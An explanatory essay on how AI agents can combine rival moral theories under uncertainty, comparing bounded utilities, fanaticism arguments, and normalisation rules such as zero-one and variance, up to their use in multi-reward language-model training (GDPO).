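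With more extreme moralities, the credences hardly matter. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* considers average utilitarianism, total utilitarianism and an invented "exponential" version, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. Suppose the options are one person with a welfare of 10, a thousand people with 1 each, and ten thousand with 0.1 each. Under exponential utilitarianism, the last option is worth about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁹. Even a credence of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ in that theory would add two billion to the option's score, while under the other two theories no option is worth more than 1,000.

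### What a shared interval guarantees

If every morality is bounded, the formula (u − m)/(M − m) rescales each one's utility u to [0,1], where m and M are that morality's lower and upper limits. The formula fails only when m equals M, which means the morality values everything equally. The designer can then give it any constant value without affecting the agent's choices. An unbounded morality lacks at least one of these limits, so the formula can't be applied to it. A designer could still use the best and worst of the options currently available, as in the table, but the scale would then change from one decision to the next.

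The agent can also consider infinitely many moralities. Its credences in them add up to 1, so the weighted sum converges and stays between 0 and 1, as the expected utility of a bounded function does. Because no term is negative, the agent gets the same answer whether it averages over moralities first or over outcomes first. In McGee's Dutch book, by contrast, the order of the additions turned a gain into a loss.

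The interval has to be the same for all the moralities. Suppose the agent gives morality n a credence of 2⁻ⁿ, and each morality n values the same outcome at 2ⁿ. Even if each morality's utility function is bounded, the outcome's expected value across the moralities is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges as in the St Petersburg game.

On a shared interval, a morality with credence c can move the total by at most c, because its contribution lies between 0 and c. In the table, C leads A by 0.16. Suppose the agent discovers a third morality and gives it a credence of 0.05, reducing the other two in proportion. C's lead from the original two shrinks to 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.152, and the third morality can reduce it by at most another 0.05. It would need a credence of about 14% or more to overturn C's lead. But when the other moralities together leave two options nearly tied, a morality with a very small credence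 can still decide between them.

The same limit lets an agent handle an infinite list of moralities by considering only some of them. If it ignores moralities with a total credence of ε, it underestimates the value of each option by at most ε, so its choice is at most ε worse than the best one. With credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an agent that considers only the first ten moralities makes a choice less than 0.001 worse than the best one.

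One can also measure how far apart two moralities are. Let the distance d between u and v be the largest gap between the values they give to the same outcome, or the least upper bound of the gaps if none is largest. On [0,1] it is never more than 1. Write u(π) for the expected utility of policy π under u. Since an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap, u(π) and v(π) differ by at most d, provided both use the same probabilities. Now let π be a best policy for u and σ a best policy for v. Then

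v(π) ≥ u(π) − d ≥ u(σ) − d ≥ v(σ) − 2d.

The middle step holds because π is best for u, and the outer steps each use the limit on the gap. A policy that is best under one morality is therefore within 2d of the best under the other. A designer may only be able to write down an approximation to the intended morality. If the approximation is never off by more than 0.01, the policy that is best under it falls at most 0.02 short of the best under the intended morality.

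The factor of 2 is necessary. If u values two options at 0.5 each and v values them at 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.1, but an agent that follows u may pick the first option and lose 0.2 by v's standard. If the utilities are unbounded, the distance can be infinite even for similar moralities, such as one that counts only humans and one that also counts each animal as a thousandth of a human.

Two moralities can be a large distance apart and still recommend the same policies, since they may disagree only about outcomes that an agent following either one would not choose. *STARC* (2023) offers a more informative measure for reward functions, which puts two functions into a standard form and normalises them before comparing them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the resulting distance runs from 0, for nearly the same ranking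 of policies, to 1, for nearly the opposite ranking. This distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong function, whereas the largest gap gives only an upper limit.

### One reckless theory is enough

Without bounds, a morality's influence need not be in proportion to its credence. Suppose an agent is almost certain of a morality with values between 0 and 1, but has a credence of one in a billion in another that counts happy lives without limit, at one unit each. Somebody offers it a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²² happy lives. The second morality contributes

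10⁻⁹ × 10⁻¹² × 10²² = 10

to the expected choiceworthiness of accepting. The first can never contribute more than 1 to anything, so the agent would sacrifice everything that the first morality values for this chance. A smaller unit for lives would only mean that the offer had to be larger.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on any particular way of comparing moralities. They call a theory reckless if, for any sure good and any positive probability, however tiny, it prefers some finite good at that probability. Others call this fanaticism. Among theories that maximise expected utility, the reckless ones are those whose values have no upper limit. Their argument makes three assumptions about prospects with finitely many outcomes:

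- Every morality in which the agent has credence ranks them by expected utility.
- The agent ranks them by expected utility too.
- If all these moralities find one prospect at least as good as another, so does the agent, and if any of them finds it better, the agent strictly prefers it. This is a Pareto assumption.

The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the moralities' utility functions, with every weight positive. This follows from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about a planner who acts for many people. If one of the moralities' functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that function's weight, so the agent is reckless.

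An exception could arise if extra lives were good without limit according to one morality and equally bad according to another, because the two might cancel. Beckstead and Thomas therefore assume that more of the payoff is better according to every morality. They also note that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when a prospect's probabilities don't depend on which morality is right.

One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting a premise. For example, following only the most likely morality violates the Pareto assumption. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) offers AI designers rules based on medians or trimmed averages instead of a plain weighted sum.

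If every morality is on [0,1], the agent's total is too, and the argument for recklessness does not apply. But fitting an unbounded morality into the interval changes some of its recommendations. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, has no best outcome, so a designer has to squash it to make it fit, and the squashed version does not recommend some long shots that the original does. An agent that has credence only in unbounded moralities, and squashes them all, may even turn down a gamble that all the originals recommend. Beckstead and Thomas think it is hard to justify giving reckless theories no credence, so a designer who wants a bounded total will probably have to include altered versions of them.

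### Sums over utility functions in AI designs

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns its goal instead of maximising a fixed one. The agent has a pool of candidate utility functions. For each possible future, it multiplies each candidate's utility by the credence it would have in that candidate after observing that future, and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the possible futures and takes the action with the highest average.

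This gives the agent a reason to find out what people want. Suppose a robot gives equal credence to two functions. One values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and the other does the reverse. Making either drink immediately is worth 0.5. If asking first costs a tenth of the drink's value but reveals the right function, asking is worth 0.9. Now suppose that somebody writes the coffee function in smaller units, so that coffee is worth 100. Making coffee without asking is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and asking is worth

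0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 90 = 45.45.

The robot no longer asks, although each function represents the same preferences as before. Dewey's formula works for any pool of functions but doesn't specify how to choose their units.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply expected choiceworthiness to agents that learn from rewards. The simplest version replaces the usual reward with a credence-weighted sum of the rewards from each moral theory. They warn that a theory whose rewards are in "micro-utils" would have far too much influence over one that uses "utils". They also doubt that utilitarianism and theories based on duties have a common scale, so they train agents with voting systems instead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids the sum by ranking the theories in order of priority.

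Most current work that builds on the value learner uses assistance games, in which a human knows the goal and a robot must infer it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot updates its probabilities for the candidate goals after each human action, and the two players' strategy maximises their expected total reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends such games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The candidates are usually goals that one person might have rather than rival moralities, but the calculation is similar. Units cause less trouble in these games because one reward formula with an adjustable parameter generates every candidate, so the choice of formula also fixes their relative scales.

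The bound is also useful in proofs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes rewards in [0,1]. One of its proofs subtracts the average reward from 1 to get a non-negative quantity, then applies Markov's inequality. The inequality limits how often such a quantity can be far above its mean, and so limits how often the reward can be far below its mean.

All of these sums use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, drop this assumption. Their example is a small firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a stock of insulin during a blockade. The robot cannot reliably predict how many people the insulin would save, so they lower its credence in utilitarianism only when it evaluates saving the insulin. They prove that varying credences between options can make an agent reject an option that every theory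 prefers.

For example, suppose the insulin scores 0.9 under utilitarianism and 0.2 under a theory of duties, while the patient scores 0.8 and 0.1, so both theories rank the insulin higher. With equal credences, the patient's overall score is 0.45. If the credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.1 for the insulin alone, the insulin scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 and loses. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and not necessarily as a fault. But the robot's doubt is about how long the blockade will last, which is a question of fact. The robot could avoid the reversal by including that doubt in the expected number of lives saved and leaving its moral credences alone.

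### Whether a unit means the same in each morality

Putting moralities on a shared interval makes it possible to add their values, but it doesn't establish that 0.1 on one morality matters as much as 0.1 on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. It seems natural that a unit of welfare should be worth the same to this person whether or not beauty has value.

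Zero-one normalisation does not satisfy this condition. Suppose that the best and worst outcomes differ by 100 units of welfare and, if beauty counts, by another 100 units of beauty. A unit of welfare is then worth 1/100 on the morality that values only welfare, but 1/200 on the morality that values both, simply because the second morality also values beauty. With equal credences in the two moralities, the agent prefers one unit of welfare, worth 0.0075, to 2.5 units of beauty, worth 0.00625. If a unit of welfare had the same value on both moralities, the agent would prefer the beauty, which would be worth 1.25 times as much as the welfare.

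In this case the two moralities at least have welfare in common. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes two with nothing in common: one values only happiness and the other only virtue. Neither contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each assigns no value to one of them. If there is no such rate, averaging the two moralities' values is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. One could map both measurements onto [0,1] and average them, but the result would not measure any quantity.

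Gracely and the philosopher Brian Hedden hold that this problem can't be solved and that expected choiceworthiness is therefore meaningless across rival theories. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection to assistance games. If human values are incommensurable, there is no true utility function for the robot to discover, and uncertainty about which function a person has differs from uncertainty about whether they have one.

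Some moralities may be purely ordinal, meaning that they rank options without implying how much better one is than another. Placing three of such a theory's options at 0, 0.5 and 1 would add information that the theory does not contain. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that many credible theories are purely ordinal. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that the gap between giving $4,999 and bombing the school is much larger than the gap between the two donations.

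The best reply to the sceptics uses cases in which a comparison seems obvious. The philosopher James Hudson gave pleasure and self-realisation as an example of values that plainly cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the case of Rebecca, who is evenly split on which of the two makes a life good. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure self-realisation, or a life with nearly the maximum of both. The last seems clearly the right choice, which would be hard to explain if no comparison made sense.

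However, Rebecca's case supports only a rough comparison. If the mixed life has 99% of each good, it maximises expected choiceworthiness whenever the full amount of one good is worth between 1/99 and 99 times the full amount of the other. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for groups of theories that share enough principles to be compared with one another, rather than for a general solution.

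A designer can test how much a decision depends on the assumption of equal units. Suppose the full range of morality 1 is worth w times the full range of morality 2. In the earlier example, option A then scores 0.6w, B scores 0.4, and C scores 0.48w + 0.28. C scores highest when w is between 0.25 and about 2.33, so a designer who thinks the two ranges are roughly comparable can choose C without fixing the exact ratio. This would not satisfy Gracely or Hedden, who think no value of w is correct.

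## Choosing the rule that fixes each morality's scale

Zero-one normalisation equalises the full ranges of two moralities' values. A designer could instead equalise another feature, such as how far the values typically lie from their average. The choice matters because different rules can lead an agent with the same moralities and credences to choose different options.

### Six rules

Suppose a morality gives n options the utilities u₁, …, uₙ, with mean μ. Each of these rules divides all the utilities by a number D:

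- Zero-one: D = max u − min u
- Max-mean: D = max u − μ
- Mean-min: D = μ − min u
- Variance: D = √(Σ(uᵢ − μ)²/n), the standard deviation
- Mean absolute difference: D = ΣᵢΣⱼ|uᵢ − uⱼ|/n², the average gap between two options picked at random
- Mean absolute deviation from the median, or MADAM: D = Σ|uᵢ − median|/n

A rule may also add a constant, for instance to put the worst option at 0, but this changes every option's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

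Suppose there are 100 options. Morality 1 gives option A a utility of 1 and the other 99 a utility of 0. Morality 2 gives 50 of the other options a utility of 1 and the rest, including A, a utility of 0. For each rule, the table lists the gap between 1 and 0 after the rule divides it by D, and the credence in morality 1 above which the agent chooses A.

| Rule | Gap in morality 1 | Gap in morality 2 | Credence needed for A |
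|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Max-mean | 1.01 | 2 | 66% |
| Mean-min | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Variance | 10.05 | 2 | 17% |
| Mean absolute difference | 50.5 | 2 | 4% |
| MADAM | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Under the variance rule, morality 1 has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995, so A is about 10 standard deviations better than the rest. Morality 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its gap is 2 standard deviations.

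It is not obvious which answer is right. An agent picking at random would choose a best option by morality 2 half the time, but by morality 1 only once in a hundred times. This is a reason to give morality 1 more influence over the one option it ranks best. But choosing A makes the difference between the best and the worst outcome for both moralities, which is a reason to treat the two gaps as equal.

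### From people to moralities

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the zero-one rule for moral uncertainty in a 2000 book. His principle of equity among moral theories assigns the same degree of rightness to each theory's best available option, and does the same for each theory's worst. *Moral Uncertainty* compares this to range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates on the same fixed scale.

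Economists already knew the rule as a way of combining different people's preferences, and Amartya Sen had called it arbitrary in 1970, since one could just as fairly set each person's worst alternative to 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that this second method is the mean-min rule when everyone ranks the same number of options. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, made a similar complaint about Lockhart's principle, asking why one should not equalise the mean and the maximum instead. He also objected that the principle can reverse the ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, argued that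 it treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

For people, the charge of arbitrariness has a formal answer. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting and applied them to preferences over lotteries. Only one method, which they call relative utilitarianism, satisfies the weakened conditions. It puts each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and adds them up. Arrow had required that society's ranking of two alternatives depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that this condition must be dropped, because one can only tell how strongly somebody prefers x to y by comparing both with other alternatives. If they are right, no rule can measure strength of preference without some dependence on a third option.

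*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) derives the same method by adding one condition to Harsanyi's axioms. Suppose a change is as good for Ann as a ten-percentage-point rise in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, and as bad for Bob as a ten-point fall in his chance, and nobody else cares. The condition requires society to be indifferent to the change. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that equating Ann's ten points with Bob's is a moral judgement, which treats people as though they had equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. That judgement is easier to accept for people than for moralities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly.

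Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defended the zero-one rule without appealing to fairness. His argument assumes that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world satisfies their preferences. On that assumption, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any satisfaction, and two people at the top must be equally well off. The argument applies only to bounded preferences.

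Hausman did not recommend the resulting comparisons, and took them as evidence that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because their actual lives lie further from the top of their rankings. Weintraub, in a note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. Even if it succeeds, it gives little reason to apply the rule to moralities. A morality on which nothing matters very much also has a best and a worst outcome, so the rule would give it the same range as any other morality.

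### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which requires that moralities with equal credence have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They use average and total utilitarianism to show how a rule can violate this principle. In a world of billions, total utilitarianism determines almost every choice if the rule sets the two theories' stakes equal in worlds with one person, and average utilitarianism does if the rule sets them equal in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

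The principle counts against max-mean and mean-min. Inverting morality 1 gives A a utility of 0 and every other option a utility of 1. If an agent has equal credence in the original and inverted versions, the two should cancel out. But under max-mean, the gap between A and the other options is 1.01 in the original and 100 in the inverted version, so the agent avoids A unless its credence in the original is 99 times as high. Mean-min has the opposite bias. The other four rules treat the two versions alike.

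Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against the zero-one rule with the example of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer. She has a credence of 1% in an absolutist morality that forbids lying, and 99% in a utilitarianism whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. The utilitarian range is therefore 20 billion lives. If the lie would save four people, each worth one happy life, saving them is worth 4/(2 × 10¹⁰), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under absolutism, lying is worse than telling the truth by the whole range, which is 1. Under the zero-one rule, Sophie should therefore tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

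The variance rule may or may not rescue Sophie's family. Suppose absolutism forbids half of all options, so that the gap between forbidden and permitted is 2 standard deviations. If the utilitarian value of her options has a standard deviation of s lives, she should lie when

0.99 × 4/s > 0.01 × 2,

which means when s is below 198. This is plausible for someone whose choices rarely affect more than a few people, but not for an agent whose decisions often affect millions.

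Examples alone cannot settle which rule to use, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define "equal say" precisely in two ways. One is geometric. A morality that gives every option the same utility has no influence, so they measure a morality's say by its distance from the nearest such uniform morality. With two options, the utilities −4 and 1 are a point in the plane, and the uniform moralities lie along the diagonal. The nearest uniform point is (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. In general, the nearest uniform morality gives every option the mean utility, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Equal distances therefore require equal variances, which is the variance rule.

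Other ways of measuring distance support other rules. If the distance is the sum of the gaps for each option, the nearest uniform morality gives every option the median value, which leads to MADAM. If only the largest gap counts, the nearest uniform morality gives every option the value halfway between the best and worst, which leads to the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they do not think it is obviously correct.

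Their other approach comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is their chance of deciding the election. Suppose nobody knows how the agent will divide its credence among moralities, and one morality gets a tiny bit more. The chance that this reverses the agent's ranking of options a and b is proportional to |u(a) − u(b)|, where u is that morality's utility function. Giving every morality the same total chance over all pairs of options leads to the mean absolute difference rule.

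But some reversals matter more than others, so one can multiply the chance of each reversal by how much it improves the choice according to the morality, which is also |u(a) − u(b)|. The product is the squared difference, and its average over all pairs is twice the variance, so this gives the variance rule.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because both approaches lead to it under the assumptions they find most natural. The voting argument is stronger because it gives a reason for squaring the differences, whereas the geometric argument assumes the squares in its measure of distance.

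### One decision or all of them

Lockhart's principle sets a new scale for every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any rule that does this can produce a cycle of choices. Their example has three moralities.

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality X | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Morality Y | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Morality Z | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are only two options, all six rules make the gap between them the same for every morality, so the agent picks the option that the moralities with more total credence rank higher. Offered A or B, it picks B, because X and Z rank B higher and have a total credence of 0.7. Offered B or C, it picks C, because X and Y rank C higher. Offered C or A, it picks A, because Y and Z rank A higher and have a total credence of 0.6. An agent that started with A and paid a small fee for each exchange would trade A for B, B for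 C, and C for A, and end up with the same option and less money.

A single scale for all three decisions removes the cycle. If the designer divides every utility in the table by 2, the overall scores are 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for C, and the agent ranks C above B and B above A whichever pair it faces. A fixed scale also answers Sepielli's point about stakes, because it lets a decision about whether to lie have high stakes under a Kantian morality and very low stakes under utilitarianism.

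This is difficult to apply because the designer needs to know which decisions the agent might face and how likely each one is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the probabilities the agent had before it learned anything, so that the scale never changes. They concede that people will often have little idea how to apply this, and say that they are describing what makes a choice correct rather than giving a procedure. But a designer needs a procedure, and if the moralities are already bounded, the zero-one rule provides one, because it can use the limits of each function and requires no probabilities.

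A scale chosen in advance can also leave a theory with almost no influence on the agent, as a commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) pointed out. Suppose the universe is equally likely to have room for 10¹⁰ or 10²⁰ lives, and the designer divides total utilitarianism's values by its expected range, about 5 × 10¹⁹. If the universe turns out to be the small one, all the lives it has room for are together worth only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on that scale. The essay's author considered a separate scale for each possible size, but a life would then count for less in a large universe, and he did not find a satisfactory solution.

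### Duplicates and irrelevant facts

That author, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, had worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but reached a different view of the zero-one rule. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he calls it the "dumbest" of the methods but finds that it has the best formal properties. He compares five rules, leaving out MADAM, and treats whole policies as the options. The rules differ on three tests, which involve reversing a morality's ranking of the options, duplicating an option, and adding an irrelevant fact, and only zero-one passes all three.

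*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* states the test for duplicates as an axiom: if every morality values two options equally, removing one of them should change nothing. The variance rule fails this test in the case with 100 options. Adding 99 copies of A, which might differ from it only in the colour of the ink on a form, means that 100 of the 199 options have a utility of 1 under morality 1. Morality 1's gap then shrinks from 10 standard deviations to 2, while morality 2's gap rises to 2.3. The credence in morality 1 required to choose A rises from 17% to 54%. Under the zero-one rule, it is 50% both before and after the copies are added.

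This failure depends on counting every option equally. A designer who weights options by probability can keep the variance the same by dividing A's weight among its copies, but only if someone recognises that they are copies.

The test for irrelevant facts is harder to pass. Suppose an agent will face one of two situations with equal probability, and has two choices in each. One morality assigns value only to the agent's choice in situation 1, the other only to its choice in situation 2, and both value the good choice at 1 and the bad choice at 0. Each morality's expected utility is 0 under half the policies and 0.5 under the other half, so its standard deviation across policies is 0.25. Now let the agent notice, in situation 2 only, which of 100 equally likely shades a distant star has. A policy can make a different choice for each shade, and in most policies the good and bad choices nearly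 balance. The second morality's standard deviation falls to 0.025, so the variance rule gives it ten times as much influence. Both moralities still have a range of 0.5, so zero-one still treats them equally.

Armstrong considers this a big worry, because an agent could never safely ignore irrelevant variables. But the problem comes from taking the variance over whole policies. If the designer instead calculates the variance within each decision and averages over decisions, splitting situation 2 into 100 identical decisions does not change the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues average this way, so the objection is much weaker against their version.

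Methods that use only rankings have related problems. For ordinal moralities, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends the Borda rule, which scores an option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a morality that prefers A to B and 40% in one that prefers B to A, so it picks A. If a third option, C, becomes available and both moralities rank it immediately below B, the credence-weighted scores become 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and the agent switches to B.

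The zero-one rule is hard to calculate for policies because it requires finding the best and worst of a vast number of them. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that this search is often intractable and that an adversary could exploit it. Variance is easier to estimate from a sample.

### Extreme wishes

The zero-one rule sets a morality's scale using only its highest and lowest utilities, so one extreme preference can determine the whole scale. Suppose a morality assigns a total difference of up to 1 to everything people can affect, but also assigns a utility of 9 to the Milky Way having an odd number of stars. Its range is 10, so after normalisation everything people can affect is worth only 0.1. A rival morality that assigns no utility to the number of stars has ten times as much influence on practical decisions.

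Armstrong's version of the rule reduces this problem by using the expected utilities of policies instead of the utilities of outcomes. If the agent can't influence the number of stars, the chance of an odd number is the same under all its policies, so the wish adds nothing to the range. But the wish widens the range as soon as the agent has some influence. A policy that could raise the chance of an odd number by ten percentage points would add 0.9 to the range and nearly halve the weight of everything else.

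The result also depends on which outcomes the designer lists. A participant in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* worried that someone could rig it by including impossible outcomes that are very good or very bad under one morality and nearly neutral under another. The participant also saw a reason not to exclude them. The agent has to choose how to combine its moralities before it knows which outcomes are impossible, and that choice shouldn't change when it learns what it can achieve.

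In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Christiano proposed ignoring remote possibilities and giving a dollar the same value in every morality. For moralities in which money has no value, a small share of everything the agent owns could replace the dollar. Armstrong replied that this makes the scale depend only on a morality's local properties, so two very similar utility functions can receive very different weights. Christiano answered that most decisions concern local changes anyway.

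Christiano then found a more serious flaw, which he attributed to a sign error in his reasoning. Suppose that two moralities have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and that each values money spent on it logarithmically, so an extra dollar is worth 1/x when x dollars are already being spent. To make a dollar worth the same in both, the designer multiplies each morality's utility by its current x. The best division of the budget then gives each morality a share proportional to its credence times its current spending. Starting from $50 each, the agent moves to $60 and $40. An extra dollar is now worth more to the morality with less money, so rescaling lowers that morality's weight, and the next division is about $69 and $31. After ten rounds the less-funded morality receives $1.70, and its share continues to fall toward zero.

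Christiano still thought the method might work for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty. He also suggested giving each morality a share of the resources for now and leaving most of the compromise until later, when people may understand the problem better.

### Paying for control

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), another essay by Armstrong, interprets several of the rules as measures of how much utility an agent would give up for a better outcome or process. Under zero-one, D is the utility that an agent with only that morality would give up to take control from an enemy who wants the worst outcome. Under max-mean, it is what the agent would give up to take control from a random process. Under mean-min, it is what the agent would give up to replace the enemy with the random process. Under the mean absolute difference, it is what the agent would give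 up to get the better of two randomly drawn outcomes instead of the worse. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

Armstrong prefers max-mean because an agent's job is to improve on chance, and he thinks including the worst outcome may invite extortion. But "random" is hard to define. If typing A selects option A and typing B′ selects option B, a random typist will choose A more often. He therefore replaced the random process with a random dictator, which picks a morality with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and follows that morality's best policy. The random dictator never picks an option that no morality would choose, and duplicating options doesn't affect it.

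This version favours moralities with high credence twice, first in the scaling and again in the weighting by credence. Suppose two moralities have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and each assigns utility 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's. Their expected utilities under the random dictator are 0.9 and 0.1, so the distances to their best outcomes are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing by these distances multiplies the first morality's utilities by 10 and the second's by 1.11. After weighting by credence, the first has 81 times as much influence as the second, although its credence is only 9 times as high.

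Armstrong notes that the individual rules all agree in perfectly symmetric cases, where relabelling the options turns one morality into the other. The designer does not have to choose between the rules in those cases.

### Learning systems

Ecoffet and Lehman built the variance rule into a reinforcement learner. For each morality i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total future value it expects according to i if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its current policy. It picks the action with the highest value of

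Σ cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where cᵢ is the credence, μᵢ(s) is the average over actions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The variance σᵢ² is an average over the states that the agent encounters, so decisions with higher stakes have more weight. But those states depend on the policy, which depends on the variances in turn. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments the variances settled down, though they constructed an example in which they cannot.

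The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, the agent could let a trolley hit several people, divert it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism favoured pushing, and a morality based on duties favoured doing nothing. With the variance rule, the agent diverted the trolley as a compromise when the two credences were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, in which each morality has an equal budget for votes and a learned strategy for using it. That agent almost never chose the compromise, because the option favoured by the morality with more credence could always win.

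Nash voting did better when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that neither morality would ever choose. The values below are for a single decision with five people on the main track.

| | Divert, hitting one | Do nothing, hitting five | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Duties | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Without the doomsday action, an agent using a variance rule applied to this decision alone diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the action, the threshold rises to 89%, because the action stretches the utilitarian scale far more than the other morality's. The zero-one rule does no better, with a threshold of 88%. In the experiments, adding the action also made the agent with the variance rule do nothing in many cases where it had diverted the trolley before. One could delete actions that rank below some alternative under every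 morality, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this solves more complicated cases.

The priority ranking in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* works without scales, but it doesn't settle conflicts between moralities of the same rank. A better scale also wouldn't prevent the reversals that Szabo and Modgil found when credences vary between options.

In 2026 the variance rule became a tool for training language models on several rewards, such as accuracy, format and length. Adding these rewards raises the same problem as adding moralities, because their scales differ. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards, then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately before adding them, which applies the variance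 rule within a single decision.

Suppose a group has two answers and one earns nothing. Under GRPO, the other answer gets a training signal of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or two. Under GDPO, it gets 0.71 for one and 1.41 for two, before a final adjustment across the batch. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO outperformed GRPO in tool use, mathematics and coding. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had up to 6.3% higher accuracy with GDPO, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit.

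Later systems adopted the method for similar reasons. *Decomposer* (2026), which turns music into programs, uses it because rewards that vary a lot can otherwise dominate the total, regardless of the weights the designer intended. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that when one reward rises as another falls, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by the sum's tiny standard deviation magnifies noise.

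*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on an image-captioning system, includes a proof that GRPO gives the same training signal to two answers with the same weighted total, even if one is strong where the other is weak. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, generally gives them different signals. But if the designer chose the weights to express how much each reward matters, answers with equal totals are equally good and should receive the same signal, so separate normalisation is an improvement only if the original scales were arbitrary.

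It also makes the effective weights change from question to question. If one answer in sixteen earns a reward, the gap between earning it and missing it is about 4 standard deviations, compared with 2 when half the answers earn it. A reward that varies by only a thousandth within a group ends up with the same spread as one that varies by 1, unless the constant in the denominator is large enough.

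Equal spreads did not guarantee the priorities that designers wanted. Liu and colleagues found that models often concentrated on the easiest reward even when another had a larger weight. Giving the easy reward only if the answer had reached a threshold on the harder one worked better, and this amounts to a partial order of priority.

### What favours each rule

If a designer has bounded every morality, the zero-one rule is the simplest choice and the best protection against duplicated options. It is most reasonable when the agent could bring about outcomes near both limits. If a limit is as remote as Sophie's ten billion lives, the designer should reconsider the limit before rejecting the rule.

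Variance is the better-supported rule for giving moralities equal influence, provided that the designer can sample the decisions the agent will face and average the variance over them. Someone who thinks moralities should have equal chances of changing a decision, regardless of how much they would gain from it, has a reason to use the mean absolute difference instead. MADAM has less support because it follows from only one of several ways to measure distance. Max-mean suits a designer who measures influence by improvement over chance and can define chance. There is little reason to use mean-min, and even Armstrong, who defends max-mean, sees no meaning in mean-min.

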